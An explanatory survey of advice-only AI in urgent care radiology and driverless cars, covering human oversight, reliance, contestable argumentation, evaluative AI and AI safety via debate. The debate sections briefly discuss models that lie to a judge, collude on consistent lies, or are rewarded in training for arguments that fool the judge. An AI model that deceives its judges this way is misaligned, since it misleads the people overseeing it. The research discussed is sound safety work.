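# AI systems that argue their case to a human decision-maker in medicine and driving

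## How a model can argue and a person decide

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems for high-stakes decisions only give advice. A model, meaning a program that has learned from data to classify images, predict outcomes or write text, recommends a course of action, sometimes with reasons, and a person decides what to do. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes its usual form, in which the AI makes a recommendation and the human accepts or rejects it. Hospitals use such systems to read X-rays and scans. Driverless taxi companies have a similar arrangement, in which remote staff answer questions sent by the cars, although it is less clear there whether the car or the person is the adviser.

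Take a patient who comes to an urgent care centre with a sore wrist after a fall. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on treatments and technologies, describes what usually follows. A nurse, advanced practitioner or doctor assesses the patient and requests an X-ray, a radiographer takes it, and a healthcare professional at the centre makes the first reading. A radiologist or other trained reporter should give a definitive report before the patient goes home, but in practice it can arrive days or weeks later. Now add a model. It marks a faint line on the bone, names a fracture as the likeliest diagnosis, and argues for a cast because a break in that place may heal badly if left alone. The clinician presses on the wrist, looks at the line again, and orders the cast or doesn't. The model proposed and argued, the clinician decided, and the clinic's staff act on the decision.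 (The five products that NICE assessed analyse X-rays to detect fractures, and four of them also pick up other problems, such as dislocations or fluid in a joint. The argument for treatment is an addition here, of a kind that a language model can write.)

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident with a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas. On the morning of January 12, 2026, the empty taxi stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The taxi's software sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the taxi then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, apparently all with human drivers, also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

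Here the software asked, a person advised, and the software acted. Waymo's letter of February 2026 to Senator Edward J. Markey describes the agent's answer as data or advice that the driving system may use or reject. In harder cases, such as a blocked street, an agent can propose a path, and the car evaluates it while staying in control of the driving, according to Waymo (2024). On this account the software decides and the human advises, the reverse of their roles in the clinic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office on the industry's remote staff, casts doubt on that. Every company had told the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin did not. Although the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, the car stopped, received a wrong answer and then drove on, which makes it hard to treat the agent's answer as a mere suggestion.

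Other companies divide the work differently. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets its remote staff give only information and advice. At May Mobility, the car can propose a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour and an agent can approve it, but the software must then validate the plan. Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

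The *final decider* is the person who must make a decision before the model's advice can have any effect. The clinician examining the sore wrist is one. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) covers only settings where a human makes every decision and the AI may advise on some or all of them. Waymo's agents mostly do not fit the definition because, according to Waymo, its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. May Mobility's agents come closer, since a plan that needs their approval presumably cannot proceed without it, even if the software can refuse the plan afterwards.

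### The right to refuse and the means to refuse

A person can have *formal authority*, which is the right to reject an AI's advice, but lack *effective authority*, which is the time, information and skill to reject bad advice and accept good advice. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, counted 16 systems in which the AI could influence users' decisions but the users had the final say. In 15 of them, the users were healthcare staff.

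In urgent care, the right to overrule software can differ greatly from the ability to do so well. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a trial of fracture-detection software, says that the first people to read an X-ray there are often resident doctors or nurse practitioners who have no specialist training in imaging and work in busy, distracting surroundings. They have the same right to overrule the software as a consultant radiologist in a quiet room, but are much less likely to do so at the right moment.

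Information is a separate problem from skill. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, discuss a prototype that helps physicians read chest X-rays. They note that physicians often want information from outside the image: how common a diagnosis is, the patient's history, and contrasting images from other people. An explanation of which pixels influenced the model's output would not supply this information or tell the clinician where the patient feels pain.

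Even a doctor with time, knowledge and skill may have reasons to accept the machine's answer. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) point to defensive medicine, in which a doctor defers to the machine to avoid being accused of negligence. They expect this to get worse as the machines get more accurate. The agent in Michigan had hardly any formal authority over the car, and the car left after the agent's "No".

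### Four ways to advise

The simplest advice a model can give is a prediction with no argument for it. For example, BoneView, a commercial fracture detector, labels an X-ray "Positive" if its score is at least 90%, "Doubt" if it is between 50% and 90%, and "Negative" if it is lower (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026, *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*).

A single model can instead recommend an action, such as putting a patient's wrist in a cast, and give reasons for it. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls this "recommend and defend" and objects that the explanation supports the AI's conclusion more than the user's own reasoning.

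Some designs offer evidence without a recommendation. In the experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, doctors first gave their own opinion on a possible spinal fracture. The software then showed them three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched their opinion and one that contradicted it, but did not classify the new case.

Finally, two advocates can argue for different answers before a human judge. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, distinguish a version in which two separate systems each argue for their own diagnosis from a milder one in which a single system presents both diagnoses and justifies each. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tried contrasting explanations on difficult spinal X-rays, using maps that highlight the image regions behind each of two opposed diagnoses. They described the clinician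 as the "ultimate authority".

A *debate-style explanation* presents an argument for or against an option, which a person is meant to weigh and respond to. A heat map over an X-ray is also an explanation, but on its own it gives a clinician little to respond to.

All these designs present arguments or evidence to someone who has a real case to decide. Developers can also use arguments earlier, to train a model. Two models argue over practice questions, a judge (a person, or a model standing in for one) picks a winner, and training adjusts the models so that winning arguments become more likely. The finished model may then be used with no opponent and no visible argument. If a bad argument fools a doctor at the bedside, one patient gets the wrong treatment, whereas if it fools the judge in training, the argument is rewarded and the model can carry the habit into every later case. Because of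 this difference, an experiment in which doctors read opposing arguments shows a good deal about doctors but very little about whether debate trains honest models.

### Following advice and rejecting it

Fregosi and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. People can rely on advice too much or too little.

*Over-reliance* means following the model's advice when it is wrong. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians on several ways of explaining an AI diagnosis and included some false diagnoses. Half of the participants trusted the false ones, despite being physicians and having explanations to look at. Trusting a diagnosis in a survey is less risky than treating a patient based on it, so the figure may not apply to a hospital ward.

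*Under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. In February 2024, the radiologists whom Gurabi and colleagues studied could consult BoneView whenever they liked. The software found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the software missed. The radiologists probably rejected the software's advice on some of the 57 and may not have looked at its output for others, but the study cannot separate the two.

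*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A tired doctor who sees "Negative" and sends the patient home after a glance at the film shows this bias even if the bone is intact, whereas over-reliance appears only when the software is wrong. The bias is therefore easy to overlook, and *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, a review, notes that the orthopaedic literature does not always measure it directly. The bias also seems to affect some readers more than others. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a mammography study from Cologne in which inexperienced readers were the most susceptible to incorrect AI suggestions, and a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers gained the most from AI help.

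Telling people to be more sceptical is not enough by itself, because a clinician who rejects more advice of every kind will follow less wrong advice but also reject more good advice. A more useful measure is the *recovery rate*, the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person still decides correctly. It needs to be read alongside a measure of how much good advice people reject.

### Driver, fallback or nobody

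For cars, the human's role depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver and must monitor the car continuously and be ready to take control at any time, according to a filing Waymo (2026) made to California's utilities regulator. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, and the person is a fallback who may attend to something else but must resume driving when the system signals. The moment when a human driver resumes control is called the *takeover*.

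A Level 4 car does all of the driving within particular areas or conditions, including stopping safely if something fails, and needs no driver. The Austin taxi was a Level 4 vehicle. Any human who takes part does so remotely, and the NTSB calls the information or advice that person provides "remote assistance".

None of this applies directly to the clinic, because the wrist case involves no action until a person decides, whereas a Level 2 or Level 3 car is already moving and the human's task is to interrupt it.

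### What human assent is supposed to buy

The basic safety claim for advice-only systems is that if nothing happens without a human's approval, a model's error cannot hurt anyone unless a human also makes an error. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) gives the usual reasons for wanting this protection: a model's success is never guaranteed, failure in a high-stakes task can be catastrophic, and ethics and sometimes law call for a person in the loop. It concluded that models could not handle such tasks fully autonomously. That conclusion no longer holds for driving, since by February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week with nobody at the wheel.

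Giving a person the veto helps only if that person can detect the errors that matter. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 10 cases out of 100. The person catches 5 of those errors but also rejects 6 of the 90 pieces of good advice. That leaves 11 wrong decisions, one more than if the person had always followed the model. These numbers are invented, but *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* reports that existing systems often fail to improve teams' final decisions significantly. Counting errors also ignores their severity, since catching four needless casts does not make up for missing one unstable spine.

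The claim also assumes that doing nothing is safe while the human decides. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion, and within the hour Waymo suspended the service. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that day, for various reasons, including waits for confirmation. Waiting can do similar harm in a clinic, where a fracture may go untreated until a radiologist responds.

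The rival views differ on four questions, and someone can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another. The first is whether arguments make people more accurate or only more confident. The second is whether clinicians, including the junior ones who make the first reading, catch the model's errors. The third is whether anyone in a car, or supervising it remotely, has time to judge. The fourth is whether the person who makes the final decision can fairly be held accountable for the outcome, whatever duties of oversight the law imposes. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* found no settled answer to the fourth question even for medicine, where the candidates for liability include the clinicians, the developers and the AI systems themselves.

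## Using one model to defend a recommendation or set out evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a model that advises doctors, with no rival model to argue against it, should recommend an action. Some want it to make a recommendation, give its reasons and change its answer when a doctor raises a good objection. Others, following the computer scientist Tim Miller, want the doctor to choose which possibilities to examine and the model to supply only the evidence for and against each one. Both groups leave the decision to the doctor, and both think that existing tools push people to accept or reject an answer in full.

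### Advice that a doctor can contest

A doctor may agree that an X-ray shows a break but doubt that it needs a cast. With an ordinary recommendation, the doctor can only accept or reject the whole thing and cannot tell the model which part is wrong. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI agents that would argue the point with the doctor. The agents' defining property, according to the paper, is *contestability*, which means that a person can challenge an output with reasons and get it revised.

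A contestable system must do more than explain its output. A heat map can show a doctor which line the model flagged as suspicious, but the doctor cannot use it to tell the model that the line is a fold in a bandage. The system must also weigh objections, because if a chatbot accepts every one, good or bad, the doctor learns nothing from its agreement.

One way to build contestable advice comes from *computational argumentation*, a branch of AI that treats a dispute as a network of arguments and calculates which of them survive. In the simplest version, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, arguments can only attack one another, and the calculation ignores their wording. Take three arguments about a prescription:

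- A: Give drug X.
- B: The patient is allergic to drug X.
- C: A later test ruled the allergy out.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The calculation first accepts every argument that has no attacker, which here means C. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, which here means B. Because A's only attacker has been rejected, the calculation accepts A too. The *accepted set* is A and C, and the model recommends the drug. In general, the members of an accepted set must not attack one another, and together they must attack every outside argument that attacks a member. A alone would fail this condition because it does not attack B.

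Now the doctor notices that the laboratory tested another patient's sample. The doctor enters this fact as D, which attacks C. Nothing attacks D, so the calculation accepts it and rejects C. With C rejected, the calculation accepts B again and rejects A. The accepted set is now B and D, and the model withdraws its recommendation of the drug without the doctor having to argue about the drug itself.

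Real disputes can be harder to settle. Suppose instead that D is a second allergy test, as reliable as the first, with the opposite result. C and D then attack each other, every argument in the network has an attacker, and the cautious calculation above accepts none of them. The arguments form two consistent sets, A with C and B with D. The most useful thing the software can do is tell the doctor that the prescription depends on which test to believe. The network also doesn't record that a severe allergic reaction is worse than a day's delay, which the doctor knows.

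Experts once had to write such networks by hand, which confined the method to narrow subjects. Vasileiou and colleagues propose having a large language model draft the arguments and attacks from sources such as patient histories, trials and guidelines, and link each argument to the passage it came from. A separate program would do the calculation and redo it whenever a physician edited the network. In their example, a physician who adds a contraindication can change the conclusion from prescribing a drug to avoiding it.

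The separate program is the method's main attraction because it allows a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what produced the output. If the doctor asks why the model withdrew drug X, the answer is the calculation itself, in which D defeats C and so B stands. But the explanation covers only what happens after the network is built. The language model could invent C or miss D, and the calculation would not reveal the error. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) concede in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that reliable extraction of arguments remains a core bottleneck. They also warn that users may contest a result with misleading evidence, on purpose or by accident. If a hurried doctor entered the wrong test result, for example, the program could produce a bad prescription and its explanation would still be faithful.

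Language models can also weigh the arguments. *Guided Reasoning* (Betz, 2024) describes a system in which a guide model prompts another model to assess the claims that rest on no further argument, sets aside the implausible ones, and works upwards to the main claim. Unlike Dung's version, this handles degrees of plausibility, but it makes every step depend on a language model's assessment.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) applies argument networks to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Its software builds a general network for each treatment option, setting out benefits and drawbacks that depend on the patient's characteristics. Because the network is general, a correction to it, even a mistaken one, can carry over to later patients, so it matters who has permission to edit. The software's treatment recommendations were highly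 competitive in tests, but user studies have not yet been done.

### What happened when people argued with a model

There is more evidence on a looser kind of exchange. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Shuai Ma and colleagues asked 153 people to predict whether a US university would admit particular applicants to graduate study. The participants had been admitted to graduate study themselves but were not admissions staff, and the applicants' profiles were synthetic.

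A group of 48 participants deliberated with the AI. They first set sliders to show how much each part of a profile, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The software then displayed the AI's figures, highlighted large differences and prompted them to discuss these in a chat window. A small statistical model produced the figures, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old, generated the AI's side of the conversation.

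The AI could change its mind, by a fixed formula. If the AI put the effect of some attribute at *O*(AI) and the person put it at *O*(human), the AI's new figure was

[(1 − *U*) × *O*(AI) + *S* × *O*(human)] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model scored the argument on nine criteria, including relevance, evidence and logic. If the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person estimates that they subtract 5, an uncertainty of 0.2 and an argument strength of 0.8 move the AI's estimate to +4, halfway between them. Any argument that scores above zero moves the AI towards the person, so a polished case for a wrong view makes the AI's estimate less accurate. Thirteen participants were unsure why or how the AI's estimates had changed.

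For comparison, 51 people made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with its figures, and then made a final choice. Another 54 worked alone. Everyone judged four cases, which the researchers had picked because people and the AI each got only about half of such cases right.

People who deliberated were right 59.8% of the time, against 52.4% for those who saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they did not do significantly better than people working alone. Over-reliance was 47% with deliberation and 65% without. Under-reliance was 32% with deliberation and 29% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The median decision took 236 seconds with deliberation, 33 with a recommendation and 23 alone.

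So the gain came from resisting bad advice, and the experiment contained a lot of it. On a wider set of applicants, the same statistical model was right 80% of the time. If people had followed and rejected its advice at the same rates there, those who deliberated would have scored about 65% and the others about 64%, while anyone who copied the model would have scored 80%. This calculation is rough, because people would probably behave differently on easier cases, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of hard ones. Ma and colleagues limit their claims to hard cases, and think deliberation may be unnecessary when either the person or the model is already very good at the task.

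It is also hard to know which part of deliberation helped. Deliberation took seven times as long as reading a recommendation, and it made people state their own view of every attribute before they saw the AI's. Three more minutes of thought might have helped without any argument. But the conversations contain some evidence that arguing mattered. The statistical model favoured American applicants over Asian ones because of a bias in its training data, and 15 of the 48 participants noticed. One asked it why it treated an applicant's Asian origin as a negative.

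A model that argues for its recommendation but cannot respond to counterarguments may do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared bare predictions with explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely on the AI more but brought no meaningful gain in accuracy. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at telling which were right. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Having models defend recommendations therefore carries a serious risk, because a model that argues well will also do so when its recommendation is wrong.

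### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the trouble comes from the recommendation itself. Miller describes two imagined friends with good judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never says which to choose. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence about what people do on a busy day, and Miller expects many of them to choose the tool that demands less work.

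Most AI advisers, like Bluster, give explanations that support the option they recommend. If a doctor asks "why not the other diagnosis?", the reply is a list of reasons against it. A doctor who suspects that the other diagnosis is correct gets no help in building the case for it. Miller adds that such a doctor has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and whether the machine's reasoning is sound. Explaining a recommendation mainly helps the doctor judge the machine's reasoning. Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, is meant to help the doctor reach a diagnosis.

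In Miller's proposal, the software may narrow a long list of possibilities to a few plausible ones. The person picks one, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. The person can then pick another, compare any two, bring in facts that the software lacks, and decide. Miller bases this on research finding that experts tend to reach a few candidates by intuition and then test them. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

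In Miller's example, the software highlights three of seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working tool of this kind. The user uploads a magnified photograph of the skin, selects one of the seven diagnoses, and sees which features of the image count for and against it. In one version, the software finds the features automatically and labels them only by number, so the user has to work out from example images what "Feature 3" might be. The developers measured the software's accuracy and left gathering skin specialists' opinions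 to later work.

Narrowing the list of diagnoses deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A shortlist with only one diagnosis is a recommendation, and if the software fades out the correct diagnosis, a doctor may never ask about it.

Miller considers evaluative AI suited to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Recommendations may still be better when stakes are low, deadlines are short or decisions are made in bulk. By these criteria, evaluative AI is a poor fit for the sore wrist in a crowded urgent care centre, where wrist X-rays are routine and the staff are hurried, and a much better fit for an odd-looking mole in a specialist clinic.

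### How much a finding should count

Both Le projects, the skin tool and the experiments below, score evidence with a statistical measure called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *e*, it is

log [*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. A weight of zero means that the finding is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the doctor learns nothing about the hypothesis from it.

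If one in five patients with a certain kind of lesion has cancer, the odds of cancer are 1:4. A doctor then makes two findings. One is four times as likely in patients with the cancer as in those without it, and the other is half as likely. Multiplying gives 1/4 × 4 × 1/2 = 1/2, so the odds are now 1:2, a probability of 33%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the logarithm of the starting odds is −2, the findings contribute +2 and −1, and the total is −1, the logarithm of 1/2.

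A doctor who sees only a tall bar for the finding in favour of cancer and a short bar for the finding against it might easily conclude that cancer is likely. But the starting odds were so low that cancer is still less likely than not. A display of weights therefore has to show how common the condition is, or rely on the doctor to remember it.

Adding weights in this way assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the cancer and also among patients without it. Within each group, having one finding must not make the other more or less likely. A third finding might nearly always accompany the first, as a scab accompanies bleeding. If the software counts it as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise from 1:2 to 2:1 and the probability from 33% to 67%, although the doctor has learned almost nothing new. This is a practical worry because symptoms often occur together.

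### Early tests on lay people

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. In the main experiment, 302 members of the public each saw 12 houses, described by six features such as age and location, and judged how likely each house was to have a low, medium or high price. The software's weights came from a model that treats these features as independent. By design, its predictions were wrong for half of the houses.

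Each participant worked under one of three conditions. Some saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. Others saw the same evidence without the prediction. The evaluative AI group saw evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The researchers measured accuracy with a *Brier score*, which penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones and is zero when performance is perfect.

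| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Compared with a recommendation, evidence for all three prices greatly reduced over-reliance and modestly improved the Brier score, without taking more time. It also raised under-reliance from 18% to 24%, a statistically significant increase. For the groups that saw no prediction, the "reliance" figures measure only whether their answers happened to match the model's.

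In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained each choice in writing. Those shown evidence for all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some of them noticed when two prices had similar support. The explanations also showed that hiding a recommendation does not protect people when the evidence behind it is misleading. For one house, the evidence strongly supported a medium price and all the participants chose it, but the true price was high. A careful reader can also often work out the hidden recommendation, because a model of this kind picks the price with the largest total weight if it starts by treating the prices as equally likely.

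A separate test in late 2024 had less favorable results. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals and asked them to estimate the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. One group had no help. The other groups saw a recommendation, the evidence, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence for and against, which represented evaluative AI.

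The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation to 0.230 for people who had the buttons, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. This order may be due to chance, but it does not support evaluative AI. People with the buttons also took longer, at about 52 seconds per estimate compared with 41 for people with no help. Only 63% of those with the buttons opened both sides of the evidence for every individual.

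Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen, while Kornowicz let people leave it unopened.
- With three prices there are rival hypotheses to explore. With a yes-or-no question about income, evidence against one answer is simply evidence for the other.
- The house-price model was wrong half the time, by design, so independence from it paid well. The income model was right for 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool.
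- Kornowicz's participants had more than three times as many facts to take in, and the scores for evidence came from a different method.
- Each of them made only four estimates, which leaves a lot of room for chance.

Kornowicz also included people working without AI, whereas Le and colleagues compared only kinds of AI help. Their study therefore shows that evaluative AI beat a recommendation from a poor model, but not whether it beats working without AI.

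*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI's help was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did differ in how much evidence people required before answering "yes".

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, separates the ability to tell cases apart from the threshold for saying yes. Suppose one reader of X-rays spots 60% of fractures and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy bones, while another spots 70% and raises a false alarm on 16%. By the theory's measure, the two are almost equally able, but the second says yes more readily. Benk and Miller found that recommendations lowered people's threshold in this way, even when people also had an explanation or tools for exploring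 alternatives. People who explored hypotheses with no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people with no AI, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a hidden bias. In their motivating example, a forensic search for a suspect, it would lead to more false accusations. But their participants were reluctant to say yes to begin with, and a lower threshold might be an improvement in a clinic that misses too many fractures. More worryingly, a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice the change. Participants who knew more about the task shifted just as much, but they were still lay people, and radiologists may behave differently.

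### Whether to withhold a good recommendation

The obvious objection to evaluative AI is that it wastes good advice. If a model has learned something true about the patient, the doctor should not have to guess it from a chart. The rise in under-reliance that Le and colleagues found directly measures this waste, and Kornowicz's best average score came from people who saw only a recommendation. In medicine, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical care, found that participants improved with a summary plus a recommendation but not significantly with a summary alone.

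Miller replies that the objection assumes a doctor who weighs recommendations properly and accepts only the good ones. In practice, people often ignore recommendations or follow wrong ones. Evidence can still convey the model's knowledge to the doctor, who remains free to notice what the model missed.

Le and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of this reply. Removing the recommendation and showing evidence for every price cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by about 7 points. If those rates stay the same whatever the model's accuracy, and everyone who avoids the model's wrong answer finds the right one, withholding the recommendation leads to more correct decisions only when the model is wrong in more than about 24% of cases. The true threshold would be higher, because some people who avoid one wrong price will choose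 another. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, withholding the recommendation would lose about six correct decisions in every hundred and gain about one.

People would surely treat a reliable model differently from an unreliable one, and the one saved decision might catch a melanoma while the six lost ones are trivial. But the calculation still favours the objection as models improve. Evaluative AI looks strongest where the model errs often, makes severe errors, or lacks information about the patient that the doctor has. On this evidence, it is hard to justify hiding a well-tested fracture detector's answer in a busy clinic.

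A compromise is to delay the recommendation. Miller's paper lists a version in which the person explores the options and chooses, and the software gives its recommendation only if it conflicts strongly enough with that choice. This keeps the first judgement independent while still drawing on the model. However, the recommendation group in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* also made a prediction before seeing the AI's and still followed 65% of its wrong advice, so committing to an answer beforehand may not be enough.

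Miller has moved closer to the researchers who want models to argue. Yin and colleagues, including Miller, propose running evaluative AI on a network of arguments that can support or attack one another. Each argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. In their example, symptoms count for or against diagnoses, which in turn count for or against treatments. If every argument starts at 0.5, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end at 0.40 and a bronchodilator ends at 0.31.

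Such a network can represent relationships that a simple list of weights cannot, such as a later test undermining an earlier one. A doctor can contest it by changing a strength or adding an argument. Several existing methods for calculating the strengths guarantee that extra evidence for a treatment never lowers its rank. It is less clear whether a small change in the starting numbers, which somebody has to choose, could reorder the whole ranking.

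The output is a ranking, which Yin and colleagues describe as the system's preferences rather than a decision. Miller warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might fix people's attention on the most likely one, much as a recommendation does. A ranked list carries the same risk, and the proposal includes no experiment on whether doctors would treat the top option as a recommendation.

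## Using two opposing advocates to inform a human judge

A doctor who reads one model's ranking of treatments relies on that model to include any reasons against the treatment it ranks first. A hospital could use a second model to present those reasons. In a *debate*, two models argue for competing answers and a judge, human or model, chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a single answer, whether or not it is correct, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

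In the sore wrist example, one model argues for a cast and points to the faint line on the X-ray. Its opponent replies that a fresh break in that place would hurt under pressure. The doctor may not know what the line is, but can press on the wrist and ask whether it hurts. Competition between the models has reduced a dispute about an image to a fact the doctor can check by hand.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a general way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. They hoped that someone who cannot solve a problem could still tell which side's arguments withstand the other side's criticism.

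### The game, and why lying might lose

Both models see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks the winner. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning whatever one model gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models for honesty instead, but the trainers have no definition of honesty in advance, so the models could collude on consistent lies.

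"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. One model says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The model for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The model for Bali answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. A complete answer would cover the whole tree of arguments and replies, which is far too large for the judge to read. The debate follows a single path through that tree, and the path is informative only because each model attacks where the other is weakest. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end.

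The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might mention, so a single fact that doesn't fit is enough to refute it. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. The honest debater says a small rectangle in the photograph contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who has called the animal a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the liar has to invent another explanation. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

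Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, with a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole of each image, and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. When the judge saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the six pixels in a debate, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. It won only 74.4% of the time if the dishonest program did not have to commit to a particular false digit at the start, so much of the benefit came from making each side state its case in advance. The programs also could not fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues are explicit that debate fails if a debater can lie about something the judge cannot check.

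In the original design of the debate game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend one it considers false. If each advocate is instead assigned a different treatment, one of them must always argue for the worse option, even when the other is clearly better.

### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues support their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program is quick but cannot solve very hard problems alone.

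With a single adviser, this judge can settle the questions in a class called NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A completed sudoku is such a proof, since the grid may be hard to fill in but is easy to check. When there is also an opponent, the judge should accept a claim if its defender can make some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* by the opponent, the judge's check still supports the defender. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, many other problems, such as working out which player wins from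 a given position in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500, and the judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent points to it. The debater must then split that half, and so on. After at most 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A debater who gives the true total at the start can't lose.

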